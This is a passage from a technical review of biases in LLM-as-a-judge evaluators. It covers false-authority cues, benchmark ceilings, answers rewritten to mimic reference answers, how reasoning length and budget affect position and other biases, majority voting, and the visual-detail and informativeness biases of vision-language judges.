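The 70B pair doesn't fit this account well. The distilled model lost 32 points in history and 26 in psychology, while Llama 3.3 lost 17 and 6. In chemistry, the distilled model lost only 2 points and Llama lost 20. The distilled model's results are erratic, though, with its history accuracy before any cue ranging from 31% to 75% across the paper's tables. Still, there is no sign that training on R1's outputs protected it from false authority in history and psychology, the two subjects that depend most on remembered facts.

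A judge doesn't need extended reasoning to resist the cue in history and psychology. Without it, GPT-4o's score went from 74% to 75% in history and from 80% to 78% in psychology, although it fell 10 points in maths and 15 in chemistry. The majority-claim test is inconclusive on this point because the paper prints identical history and psychology results for both thinking judges, which looks like a copying error.

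### The same judges on two benchmarks

Norman and colleagues ran their 21 judges on MT-Bench, RewardBench and JudgeBench. Most of the judges had no built-in reasoning, so the comparison shows the effect of the items, not of thinking. The judges' agreement with the labels ranged from a kappa of 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench, a spread of 13.5 points, and from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench, a spread of 60.4 points. The spread on RewardBench was 28.1 points.

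JudgeBench separated models that had scored almost the same on MT-Bench. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench. Their MT-Bench scores were 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457, which alone would suggest almost no progress in two years. Rankings also changed between the two benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th.

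Norman and colleagues call the narrow range of scores on MT-Bench a ceiling effect. The ceiling seems to come more from noisy labels than from easy items. With ties excluded, each of the 21 judges agreed with the human labels 79–85% of the time, and the humans in the original study agreed with one another 81% of the time. A better judge has little room to score higher against such labels, even if many of the pairs are hard.

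Position flips became more common on JudgeBench, rising from 9.9% to 17.3% on average among the 17 judges tested for consistency. Llama 3.3 70B went from 7.7% to 25.3%. But four judges flipped less often on JudgeBench:

| Judge | Flips on MT-Bench | Flips on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

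The paper mentions only the first two and suggests that some current systems judge harder items more consistently. A simpler explanation is that JudgeBench isn't harder than MT-Bench for those two. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each agreed with 96% of JudgeBench's labels, so for them one answer was usually clearly better. MT-Bench contains many pairs of answers that are similar in quality, which are close calls even for a strong judge.

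### Answers altered to match the reference

A reference answer or a rubric normally makes an item easier to judge, but a bad answer can also be written to imitate it. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a benchmark called ComplexEval. Its basic part has 1,056 pairs of answers from 12 types of task. For each pair, a model wrote a reference answer and a rubric. GPT-4o mini then rewrote the worse answer to resemble the reference or fit the rubric, under limits meant to preserve its meaning. The table gives accuracy in percent without and with the reference in the judge's prompt.

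| Judge | Original pairs | Altered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.1 → 69.8 | 60.9 → 60.5 |
| QwQ-32B (thinking) | 68.6 → 72.6 | 62.1 → 61.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.2 → 74.0 | 59.7 → 58.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (thinking) | 72.3 → 72.9 | 64.3 → 59.8 |

The reference made all four judges more accurate on the original pairs and less accurate on the altered ones. Rubrics changed accuracy less, by −0.3 to +1.7 points on the original pairs and by −2.2 to −0.6 points on the altered ones.

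Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more vulnerable to this kind of bias. In both pairs, the thinking judge lost more accuracy than the standard judge when it saw the reference, but it remained more accurate. Only R1's loss, 4.5 points, was large.

Rewriting the answers lowered accuracy more than the reference did. V3's accuracy fell by 9.5 points on the altered pairs before it saw any reference. Some rewritten answers may have become more tempting, and others may have become better by borrowing correct material. In the second case, the original label would no longer be right, and the test would count a reasonable verdict as bias.

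A smaller, harder part of ComplexEval targets specific weaknesses. In one test, the researchers restyled answers to share the reference's structure and phrasing. For olympiad maths, they counted how often a judge missed an error it had previously found, and for role-play dialogues, how often the judge's score rose by at least 10 points. The table gives these rates in percent for unaltered and restyled answers.

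| Judge | Maths | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27 → 40 | 15 → 14 |
| QwQ-32B (thinking) | 11 → 27 | 15 → 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15 → 31 | 4 → 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (thinking) | 8 → 32 | 13 → 30 |

Restyling affected thinking and standard judges about equally in maths, but it affected thinking judges much more in role-play. A judge that reasons longer may compare an answer with the reference in more detail, and role-play involves no calculation that could correct a misleading resemblance. In the basic part too, thinking judges were more robust on simple tasks but lost this advantage on complex ones.

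More content can overload a judge even without a misleading cue. In role-play dialogues with up to 20 planted faults, judges that checked all criteria at once reported no more than about 15. Checking one criterion at a time removed that limit, but the judges then reported one or two faults in dialogues that had none.

### Dilemmas with more steps

ComplexEval's tasks differ in many ways besides complexity. *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?* (Sovrano, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) measures complexity more directly. The researchers used language models to expand 16 handwritten software-engineering dilemmas into about 2,400, each offering two options. Every dilemma has a neutral version and one with wording that hints at the wrong option. The researchers translated both versions into Prolog, a logic programming language, and kept only pairs that led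 to the same decision in the same number of steps. Sensitivity is the share of pairs on which a model's choice changed with the wording.

From the simplest dilemmas (up to 4 steps) to the most complex (more than 11), sensitivity rose for five of the eight biases:

| Bias | Change in sensitivity, in points |
|---|---|
| Confirmation (favouring an existing belief) | +33.7 |
| Framing | +23.1 |
| Availability (overrating what comes easily to mind) | +9.8 |
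| Bandwagon (following the majority) | +8.8 |
| Anchoring (relying on the first information given) | +3.8 |
| Overconfidence | no clear change |
| Hindsight | −17.3 |
| Hyperbolic discounting (preferring quick rewards) | −17.7 |

The increases fit the logistic account, since a hint should change a model's judgment more easily when its confidence in the logic is lower. The two decreases don't fit, and they occurred for the biases that affected the models most overall. The number of steps is therefore a poor general measure of how susceptible a judge is to bias.

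Some of the increase may also be random instability in the models' answers. The model that generated a dilemma had to solve the neutral version consistently, but the other models tested on it did not have to. Longer problems give those models more chances to change an answer for no reason.

### When the label is in doubt

Close comparisons tend to have less reliable labels. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, human judges were inconsistent on 33% of comparisons in the complex tasks. A benchmark that treats a single human verdict as correct would penalise a model judge for many defensible choices.

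Items can also be hard for models and easy for people. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) separates a summary's quality from its difficulty, measured by how far its ratings depart from what its quality would predict. Human and model panels could agree on which summaries were good but differ on which were hard to rate. Features of the summary, its source text and the system that wrote it partly predicted which summaries were hard only for the models. Picking hard items by asking people may therefore miss those that are hard for a model judge.

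Picking harder items by disagreement among judges has a different drawback, because the selection itself guarantees some of the disagreement measured on them. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that switching the judge model changed accuracy by 1.2 points on average over all their exam answers, but by 12.7 points on the ambiguous ones. Two judges that differed only in the model disagreed on 36.5% of the ambiguous items. Those items seem to have been selected in this way, as the ones on which judges fell short of near-agreement.

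## Does more reasoning reduce bias or add to it?

Letting a model reason more has no consistent effect on its bias. Raising the effort setting lowered bias in some tests and left it about the same in others, and extra reasoning made some models easier to distract. Many studies instead compare a model's long reasoning traces with its short ones. This is much weaker evidence, because models tend to reason longer on questions that are hard for them, where the same bias changes more answers.

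### Longer traces on harder questions

*More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) makes the most direct case that reasoning adds to bias. It covers 13 model configurations on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). In 12 of the 13, longer reasoning traces were associated with more position bias. After controlling for accuracy, the partial correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.41.

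Difficulty could also explain a link between longer reasoning and more bias, because hard questions make the model write more and make a fixed bias easier to see. *Judging the Judges*, using more than 150,000 evaluations by 15 judges, found that position bias depends strongly on the quality gap between two answers and only weakly on the length of the prompt's parts.

Controlling for accuracy removes some of this problem, but accuracy is only a rough guide to how hard a question was for the model. The logistic model from earlier shows how much can remain. Suppose half the questions on a two-option test have a quality gap $d$ of 4 and the other half have a gap of 1, and the model writes long traces only on the harder half. Its bias $b$ is 0.5 on every question, so reasoning has no effect on bias. If the bias score is whether the answer flips when the options swap places, the harder questions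 flip 42% of the time and the easier ones 4%.

| Control for accuracy | Correlation between trace length and flipping |
|---|---|
| None | 0.45 |
| One separate right-or-wrong result per question | 0.43 |
| Accuracy over the same two orders | 0.16 |

Correlations in the published range can therefore appear even when reasoning has no effect on bias. The example is artificial, with only two kinds of question, so we can't use it to estimate how much of the published correlation comes from difficulty. A better control would estimate each question's difficulty from many repeated runs.

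*More Thinking, More Bias* also cuts reasoning traces short and presents the results as causal evidence. Truncation is an improvement because it varies the amount of reasoning on the same question, which holds difficulty fixed. However, it forces the model to answer from unfinished reasoning. A model given a small budget from the start may reason differently, for example by going straight to a comparison of the two most likely options. A cut at a fixed number of tokens also affects only the traces that reach it, and those come mostly from hard questions.

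### When longer traces go with less bias

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found the opposite relationship for a different kind of bias. They asked models to estimate odd quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt added that the user had a bet with a friend. If the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, they would donate to a good cause, and if it fell on the other side, to a bad one. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet should land on the good side half the time. The bias score is

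$$\text{bias} = 2\,[P(\text{good side}) - 0.5],$$

which is 0 for no lean and 1 for a model that always lands on the good side. The scores of recent models ranged from 0.16 for GPT-5.6 to about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The researchers then sorted each model's answers into five equal groups by trace length. In most models, the groups with longer traces were less biased, with the Qwen models and Gemini 2.5 as the exceptions. For Claude Opus 4.7, the pattern held within eight of the nine questions, so it didn't come from mixing easy and hard questions.

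Even so, Betley and colleagues warn against concluding that longer reasoning prevents bias. Most models reasoned for longer, and produced more estimates along the way, when their first estimate fell on the bad side of the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 finished on the good side 92% of the time when it began there (a bias score of 0.84) and 48% of the time when it began on the bad side (−0.04). If most of the long traces began on the bad side, they will look almost unbiased as a group.

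But the model was probably still biased in those traces. Nearly half of them crossed from the bad side to the good side, while only 8% of the others crossed in the opposite direction. Some of this asymmetry may be because long traces tended to begin closer to the threshold, where crossing is easier. In every model, the last estimate in the trace was more biased than the first. So bias can grow during a trace even though longer traces are less biased on average.

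Bias can also lengthen the trace. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The First Impression Problem* that reasoning models guess an answer immediately and tend to reflect excessively when their later reasoning contradicts that guess. They support the causal claim with two interventions. A judge that leans toward the first of two answers might therefore write its longest traces when the second is better. Long traces would then correlate with bias even if the extra reasoning was correcting the bias.

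Reasoning length is also a weak predictor of correctness on tests of social bias. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) found correlations of only −0.15 to −0.23 between the two, and *BiasTrace* (2026) found that excessive deliberation predicted biased answers even after accounting for length.

### Requested reasoning and natural reasoning

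Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, measured the effect of reasoning length in two ways on the same tasks. In the "natural" setup, they sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length. This holds the question fixed, but a response may be long because the model has already made a mistake. In the "controlled" setup, they asked for different amounts of reasoning, using token budgets and phrases from "don't think" to "ultrathink". For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in effort levels.

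One task, Misleading Math, opens with a sentence such as "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2, but the researchers inserted up to five distracting statements with irrelevant numbers, such as probabilities, between the opening and the question.

| Model | More reasoning requested | Longer of five natural responses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Similar fall |
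| DeepSeek-R1 | No comparable fall | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| o3 | Stable | Slight fall |

The natural length of a model's responses can be a misleading guide to how more reasoning affects accuracy. R1's long responses were far less accurate than its short ones, but asking it to reason more did not reduce its accuracy by a comparable amount. On logic puzzles with interlocking clues, o3-mini became more accurate with a larger reasoning budget, even though its longer natural responses were less accurate.

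Claude Opus 4's fall in the controlled setup is better evidence of harm. In its traces, the model considered the simple answer, then returned to the distractors and tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, which may explain the fall. This resembles Huang and colleagues' explanation of why thinking judges favor long, detailed answers. The prompt's wording may also have contributed, since "ultrathink" could suggest that a trivial question has a catch.

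The harm depends on the model and the task. When the distractors were snippets of Python code, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80% with more requested reasoning, while o3's improved. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, models stayed highly accurate with extended reasoning. A larger reasoning budget may therefore help a judge grade clean maths answers but hurt it on answers full of irrelevant material.

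### Raising the budget in bias tests

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tests whether larger reasoning budgets reduce six biases familiar from psychology, including anchoring and framing. It uses 30 management scenarios, five for each bias. Each scenario has a neutral version and one with an irrelevant manipulation, such as a number that might act as an anchor. Models answered each version ten times on a 7- or 11-point scale. The bias score is the shift in the average answer between versions, divided by the length of the scale. For example, a move from 4.0 to 5.2 on the 7-point scale scores $1.2/6 = 0.2$.

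Kraishan compared reasoning models from four families with standard counterparts. On average, the reasoning models' answers shifted by 0.031 more (95% interval −0.010 to +0.074). The standard models' answers shifted by around 0.25, so the interval runs from a reduction of about 4% to an increase of about 30%. This is fairly strong evidence against a large benefit on these 30 items, but much weaker evidence about other scenarios, since five items can't represent a bias such as framing. The measure also ignores the direction of a shift, so random variation inflates it.

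The same study raised the token budget for each reasoning model, but a larger budget often did not produce more reasoning. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens at three of the four budgets (the fourth was 4,096 tokens).

| Model | Ceiling of 0 | Ceiling of 1,024 | Ceiling of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,617 |
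| Qwen3 thinking | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,436 |

No model's bias fell reliably with a higher limit on reasoning tokens, but only Claude's result is a useful test of the limit, because only Claude's reasoning varied widely from zero. Its bias score changed by +0.003 for each doubling of tokens, which is indistinguishable from no change. For GPT-5.1, the service that relayed the requests converted the limit into an effort level, and all three limits above zero produced the same amount of reasoning. Reasoning couldn't be turned off for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and both often exceeded the limit.

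On four of the six biases, however, all seven models shifted in the opposite direction from people, and more reasoning moved Claude and GPT-5.1 slightly further that way. Anchoring was the exception, with every model moving toward the number in the prompt. Telling models to restate that number before answering reduced anchoring on all five items, but only by 0.015 on average, and the result fell just short of statistical significance. Kraishan contrasts this reduction with the lack of improvement from extra reasoning, but the contrast is weak because the comparison of reasoning budgets could easily have missed a change that small.

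Xu and colleagues varied reasoning effort in a task much closer to everyday judging. They gave judges a story and a rubric with five possible scores, then moved the scores to different places in the list. An unbiased judge should choose the score in each place equally often. A chi-squared statistic measures departure from this pattern, with values above 9.49 significant at the 5% level. For gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model, the statistic fell from 151 at low effort to 43 at medium, then rose to 58 at high.

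The drop at medium effort is large, but the rise from 43 to 58 at high effort may be noise. Each statistic summarises 5,760 choices, covering 576 combinations of story and criterion, each in ten orders. If the choices were independent, a difference as large as that between 43 and 58 would arise by chance nearly half the time. Medium effort therefore seems to have helped this judge, and high effort had no clear further effect. Even the lowest value is well above the significance threshold, so no setting removed the bias. More effort didn't reliably improve agreement with human ratings either.

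Betley and colleagues found that higher effort settings led to less bias in the donation bet and in a task where models had to choose randomly between leisure activities. The researchers chose the effort setting, so the model's first estimate can't have determined it. The effort result is therefore better evidence than the relationship between trace length and bias in the same study. It suggests that more reasoning did help, even though the estimates became more biased during each trace.

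### Why more reasoning could do both

More reasoning may simply make a model more decisive. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) proposes that thinking makes the model more confident in whichever answer it is already leaning toward, which resolves some biases and creates others. In the logistic model, doubling a judge's decisiveness doubles both the quality gap $d$ and the bias $b$. The table gives the visible difference between the two orders for a judge that starts with $b = 0.5$.

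| Original quality gap $d$ | Before | After doubling $d$ and $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.5 points | 46.2 points |
| 1 | 19.5 points | 22.2 points |
| 2 | 10.7 points | 4.1 points |

The same change in the judge more than halves the visible bias on clear pairs and nearly doubles it on equal ones. A study would therefore find that reasoning reduces bias if most of its items were easy, and increases it if most were close. It is still unknown whether real judges behave this way, but if they do, the mix of items would explain some of the conflict between studies, even if reasoning works the same way in all of them.

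*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) provides some indirect support. In it, four small models made economic choices with and without an instruction to explain their reasoning first. The table gives their estimated position bias, where zero means none.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 2.628 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 | 1.520 |
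| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 | 2.134 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.305 | −1.141 |

Reasoning also made the models' choices generally more deterministic. If the bias estimates are in log-odds, as is usual for such estimates, this would raise them even if the underlying preference stayed the same. It can't explain the result for Qwen3, whose preference changed direction. Qwen3's reasoning text seems to have created a new preference, or at least replaced the old one. These models wrote explanations because the prompt asked for them, so the results may not apply to the longer reasoning of models trained to think.

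For a judge using a rubric, worked reference points reduced position preference more than asking for a written explanation did. Xu and colleagues found that a step-by-step prompt lowered the average strength of the preference by only 8%, while two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, lowered it by 34%. Telling the judge to ignore the order lowered it by 1%.

### More verdicts from the same judge

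An evaluator can also spend extra compute on several verdicts instead of a longer trace. This makes the final verdict steadier, but it can't correct a mistake that the judge makes most of the time. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, separate these two sources of error. For a pair with one correct and one incorrect solution, let $p$ be the probability that the judge's final ranking puts the incorrect one first. Then

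$$p = \underbrace{p^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

A judge has high variance when its ranking changes from one run to the next, and high squared bias when it keeps making the same mistake. "Bias" here means any systematic error, including favoring answers in one position, favoring polished answers or solving the problem incorrectly.

Suppose a judge is wrong 20% of the time on each of 80 pairs and 90% of the time on each of 20 others. The evaluator collects independent verdicts on each pair and takes the majority.

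| Verdicts per pair | Error on the 80 | Error on the 20 | Overall error | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 34.0% | 0.194 | 0.146 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 99.1% | 24.5% | 0.199 | 0.045 |
| 21 | 0.1% | almost 100% | 20.1% | 0.200 | 0.001 |

Voting nearly eliminates errors on the first group but makes errors on the second group almost certain. With 21 verdicts, the judge is very consistent but still gets about a fifth of the pairs wrong.

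Buvanesh and colleagues found much the same pattern when models judged their own solutions to maths, coding and puzzle problems. Their method, SCORPIO, repeatedly sorts the solutions into random groups, scores each group together and averages the scores. Increasing the number of rounds from 10 to 20 reduced variance by 19–28% but changed squared bias by at most 8%. At 20 rounds, bias accounted for 66–87% of the remaining error. The researchers estimate that this share would reach 91–99% with unlimited rounds, but this extrapolates a fitted curve well beyond the data.

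Bias fell during the first few rounds. Averaging helps when the correct solution has the higher expected score and ranks second only because of random variation, but it makes choosing the incorrect solution more likely when that solution has the higher expected score.

Showing the judge several solutions at once could correct such a mistake. One maths problem asked for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers. One solution wrongly assumed that all three were greater than 1 and gave 576 instead of 1/576. GPT-OSS-20B gave this solution full marks in 19 of 20 separate evaluations. When it scored the same solution in random groups of four, it gave it a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 evaluations. In one of these groups, it compared a solution that reached 1/576 with three that reached 576, and took into account that the numbers could be below 1.

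Replacing Qwen3.5-4B with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge of Qwen's solutions also reduced ranking error, from 0.17 to 0.07 in maths and from 0.23 to 0.13 in coding. This was partly because GPT-OSS-20B is a more capable model. But judges with similar overall bias can also make different mistakes. On the coding problems, Gemma-4-E4B had almost the same squared bias as Qwen3.5-4B, yet in 13.9% of cases only one of the two judges ranked the pair correctly. Combining such judges might therefore correct errors that would remain if either one judged the same problem repeatedly.

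The simplest way to address position bias is to vary the order. Xu and colleagues compared several ways of averaging a judge's rubric scores by how much each improved agreement with human ratings. Averaging over three different orders achieved 70% of the improvement from ten balanced orders, and five achieved 87%. Repeating one order ten times achieved only 8%. The judge ran at temperature 0, so the repeated verdicts were nearly identical and left little random error to average out. Repetition might have helped more at a higher temperature, but it would not have removed the effect of using a single order. *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems* (Byerly and Khashabi, 2024) also identifies position bias as an obstacle to this kind of repeated sampling when prompts are long.

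### Randomising the budget

To test whether more reasoning changes bias, researchers could run one model on the same pairs of answers, randomly assign each run no reasoning, a small budget or a large one, and compare the runs by assigned budget. Grouping them by trace length instead would reintroduce the problems with difficulty and first guesses. Researchers would still need token counts to check that the budgets produced different amounts of reasoning, which did not happen for GPT-5.1 in Kraishan's study.

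The pairs should range from nearly equal answers to clear differences in quality, and each pair should appear in both orders. The logistic model then gives different predictions for the visible position bias.

| Effect of extra reasoning | Nearly equal pairs | Clear pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the bias $b$ | Falls | Falls |
| Widens the quality gap $d$ | No change | Falls |
| Makes the judge more decisive | Rises | Falls |

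Only the nearly equal pairs can distinguish the three cases. If extra reasoning halved a bias of 0.5, the visible difference on equal pairs would fall from 24.5 to 12.4 points. Detecting that change with 80% power would take about 520 independent pairs per order at each budget. If reasoning doubled the bias instead, about 140 pairs would be enough.

The same design would work for length or polish if the second test used a neutral version of each answer instead of reversing their order. Researchers would need to put the misleading feature on the better answer in half the pairs, because otherwise a judge that penalizes the feature could appear unbiased.

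## Does thinking help when the judge must look at an image?

Thinking helps less reliably when the judge must look at an image than when it only reads text. It helps most clearly with small models and with verdicts that depend on the reasoning in an answer. When the verdict depends on a visual detail, such as the number of stripes in a logo, thinking usually adds only a few points of accuracy. It can also make a judge less likely to detect that an answer describes a different picture.

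### Why images are different

A vision-language model converts an image into tokens and processes them together with the text of the prompt. It can refer back to the image tokens at any time, but everything it adds while reasoning is text. If it misreads a bar on a chart as 60 instead of 40 and writes that number down, every later step can follow correctly from the wrong number. The model has to look at the chart again to find the mistake, because rechecking the arithmetic won't reveal it.

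In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), Tian, Zou and colleagues measured how answers change as reasoning gets longer. They interrupted three reasoning models at punctuation marks and line breaks and made them answer immediately. Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off or fell. The fall was clearest on MMStar and HallusionBench, the two benchmarks that depend most on visual detail. There, accuracy finished more than 2 points below its peak, losing most of the gain from reasoning.

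GPT-5 also sorted one model's wrong answers by cause. About 55% came from misperceiving the image, 33% from faulty logic, and the rest from wrong or missing knowledge. Stopping the reasoning earlier would have corrected many of the perception errors (32% in one passage of the paper, a majority in another). That measure is generous, though, because it counts an error as corrected if the model was right at any earlier stopping point. HallusionBench's questions are yes-or-no, so a model that changed its answer even once before ending on the wrong one must have had the right one earlier.

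Tian and colleagues blame "visual forgetting", in which a model attends less to the image as its reasoning gets longer. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. In an example from a maths benchmark, the share of attention going to the image fell to almost nothing as the reasoning grew. Some of that fall is unavoidable, because attention is divided among more tokens. If a model spread its attention evenly over 1,000 image tokens and 200 text tokens, the image would get 83% of it. After 4,000 tokens of reasoning, the same even spread would give the image 19%.

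The paper's interventions are better evidence that the fading does harm. Inserting the image again at four points in the reasoning raised final accuracy by about 1.5 points over ordinary reasoning. Inserting a reminder such as "I have to look back" also helped, but less. The paper calls visual forgetting the fundamental cause that holds back visual reasoning, but a 1.5-point gain is weak support for such a strong claim.

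These models were answering questions, not judging. A judge's prompt also contains the candidate answers, which describe the image in words and give the judge more text to rely on.

### Matched pairs in Multi-Crit

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared thinking and standard judges directly. Each judge saw an image, a question and two answers, and chose the better answer on one criterion at a time, such as clarity or freedom from invented details. The test has 1,000 of these judgments in its open-ended part, on image descriptions and everyday questions, and 425 in its verifiable part, on maths, science and coding problems and visual puzzles.

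In the verifiable part, the two answers to a problem are either both correct or both incorrect, so the judge has to assess the working instead of the result. The researchers also dropped every pair where three strong judges agreed about overall quality, which left mostly close comparisons.

InternVL3.5 is a hybrid model, while Qwen3-VL comes in separate Instruct (standard) and Thinking versions. The table gives average accuracy over the criteria, in percent, first for the standard judge and then for the thinking judge. The last column gives the share of verifiable problems on which the judge got every criterion right.

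| Pair | Open-ended | Verifiable | Every criterion right (verifiable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.1 → 61.0 | 62.0 → 65.9 | 27.8 → 32.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.2 → 60.6 | 56.9 → 70.7 | 16.7 → 38.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.4 → 65.1 | 71.4 → 69.8 | 40.5 → 37.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.5 → 64.9 | 71.4 → 73.9 | 39.7 → 43.7 |

Thinking helped both 8B judges, more on verifiable problems than on open-ended answers. It had no measurable effect on the larger judges on open-ended answers. On verifiable problems, Qwen3-VL-32B gained about ten correct verdicts out of 425 and InternVL3.5-38B lost about seven, but either change could easily be due to chance. The prompt asked every judge to write a detailed justification before its verdict, and a large model may get most of the benefit of reasoning from that justification alone.

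Much of the large gain for Qwen3-VL-8B came from following the stated criterion. Often one answer was better on one criterion and the other answer was better on another. In such cases among the verifiable problems, the Instruct judge judged both criteria correctly 19% of the time, below the 25% expected from random guessing. It tended to prefer the same answer on every criterion. The Thinking judge got both right 51% of the time. Huang and colleagues found the same benefit in models that judge text.

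OpenAI's models show a similar split between the two kinds of task, although they aren't a matched pair. GPT-4o and the thinking model o4-mini both scored about 70% on open-ended answers. On verifiable problems, o4-mini scored 81% and GPT-4o still scored 70%. o4-mini's lead was widest, at 79% to 55%, on factual accuracy, which includes spotting invented visual details. However, GPT-4o was one of the three judges used to filter the items, and removing the pairs on which all three agreed may have lowered its score.

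Training a model to solve visual problems doesn't automatically make it a better judge. Xiong and colleagues tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that developers had tuned with reinforcement learning on tasks such as maths and charts. All three were better than the original at solving problems but worse at recognising when two criteria favoured different answers.

### When the fuller answer is wrong

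An image judge can often reach a verdict without using the image. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, ran six judges on two benchmarks with and without the image. GPT-4o agreed with human preferences on 66.5% of pairs in one benchmark when it had the image and on 65.5% when it didn't. Across all judges and both benchmarks, adding the image changed accuracy by −1 to +4 points.

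The researchers trace this to informativeness bias, a preference for the answer with more explanation, facts or context, even if the image contradicts it. In their example, the judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park. The first answer was, correctly, that the image doesn't show the name. The second was a name, with the claim that it is inscribed on a bench. The judge picked the second, although the same model, when asked the question directly, answered that the name couldn't be determined.

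To measure the bias, the study had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image, then split the pairs by whether people had preferred that answer. As a judge, GPT-4o was right on 85.3% of the pairs where people preferred the more informative answer and on 26.3% of the rest. A judge that merely found the second group difficult would score near 50%, so 26.3% reflects a real preference for the more informative answer. GPT-4o's own picks defined the groups, which could exaggerate the gap between its two scores, but other judges had large gaps too.

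Under the earlier logistic model, these two accuracies imply a bias $b$ of about 1.4 and a quality gap $d$ of about 0.4, assuming the quality gap is the same in both groups. The preference for detail then influences the verdict nearly four times as much as the difference in quality.

The benchmark hides most of this because people preferred the fuller answer in 68% of its pairs. If that share were 50%, GPT-4o's accuracy would fall from 66.5% to about 56%. Length isn't the main cause either, because GPT-4o's accuracy gap between those pairs and the rest only shrank from 59 points to 45 when the researchers kept only pairs with answers of similar length.

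They also tried two ways of making the judge use the image. In the first, the judge answered the question itself and used its answer as a reference. In the second, called BIRCH, the judge corrected both candidates against the image, merged the corrected versions into a single reference, and compared the original candidates with that. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy in percent.

| Method | People prefer fuller answer | People prefer other answer | All pairs |
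|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 85.3 | 26.3 | 66.5 |
| Own answer as reference | 80.7 | 31.8 | 65.1 |
| BIRCH | 90.1 | 45.3 | 75.8 |

Having the judge answer the question first, as a thinking judge would often do unprompted, slightly lowered overall accuracy here. The judge's own answer was usually brief, so the judge rejected correct details in the candidates that its answer didn't mention. BIRCH worked better because the judge had to check each detail in the candidates against the image, but it roughly doubled the running time of the one model the researchers timed. Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o did worse than chance when the fuller answer was the wrong choice.

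The study has no matched pair of thinking and standard judges. But its results suggest that the content of the reasoning matters more than its length, since a judge could write a long comparison of two answers without checking what either says about the image.

### Visual errors in fluent answers

Judges' preference for fluent text makes some visual errors much harder to catch than others. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) edited correct answers in two ways. One version contains a false visual detail but keeps the reasoning sound, while the other contains both a visual error and bad reasoning.

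| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Correct | Three red cups and two blue cups make five. |
| Visual error only (hard) | Four red cups and two blue cups make six. |
| Visual error and bad reasoning (easy) | Four red cups and two blue cups make nine. |

A judge can reject "nine" without looking at the photo, because four and two don't make nine, but to reject "six" it has to count the cups. The judges in the study picked the correct answer over easy wrong answers like "nine" more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy dropped by over 10 points on hard ones like "six". A benchmark in which wrong answers usually contain both a visual error and a reasoning error would therefore overstate how well a judge uses images.

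Testing judges only on the easy version would overstate the value of thinking. Checking the sum widens the quality gap on that version, as it does for maths in text. On the hard version, thinking for longer helps only if the judge looks at the photo again.

Park and colleagues then tested whether the judges had misperceived the image or had ignored what they perceived. For each pair with only a visual error, they asked the judge the question directly. They counted a preference for the wrong candidate as poor perception if the judge also got the direct question wrong, and as anchoring on the candidate's text if it answered correctly.

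| Judge | Poor perception | Anchoring | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
| Flex-Judge after training | 6.7% | 7.6% | 14.3% |

Anchoring accounted for 54% of the first judge's errors and 60% of the second's. These figures probably overstate how often a judge relies on the text over its own perception. A direct question tells the model what to look for, but a judge reading a long answer has to work out which claims to check. The judges may have made some of the anchoring errors because they never checked the false detail.

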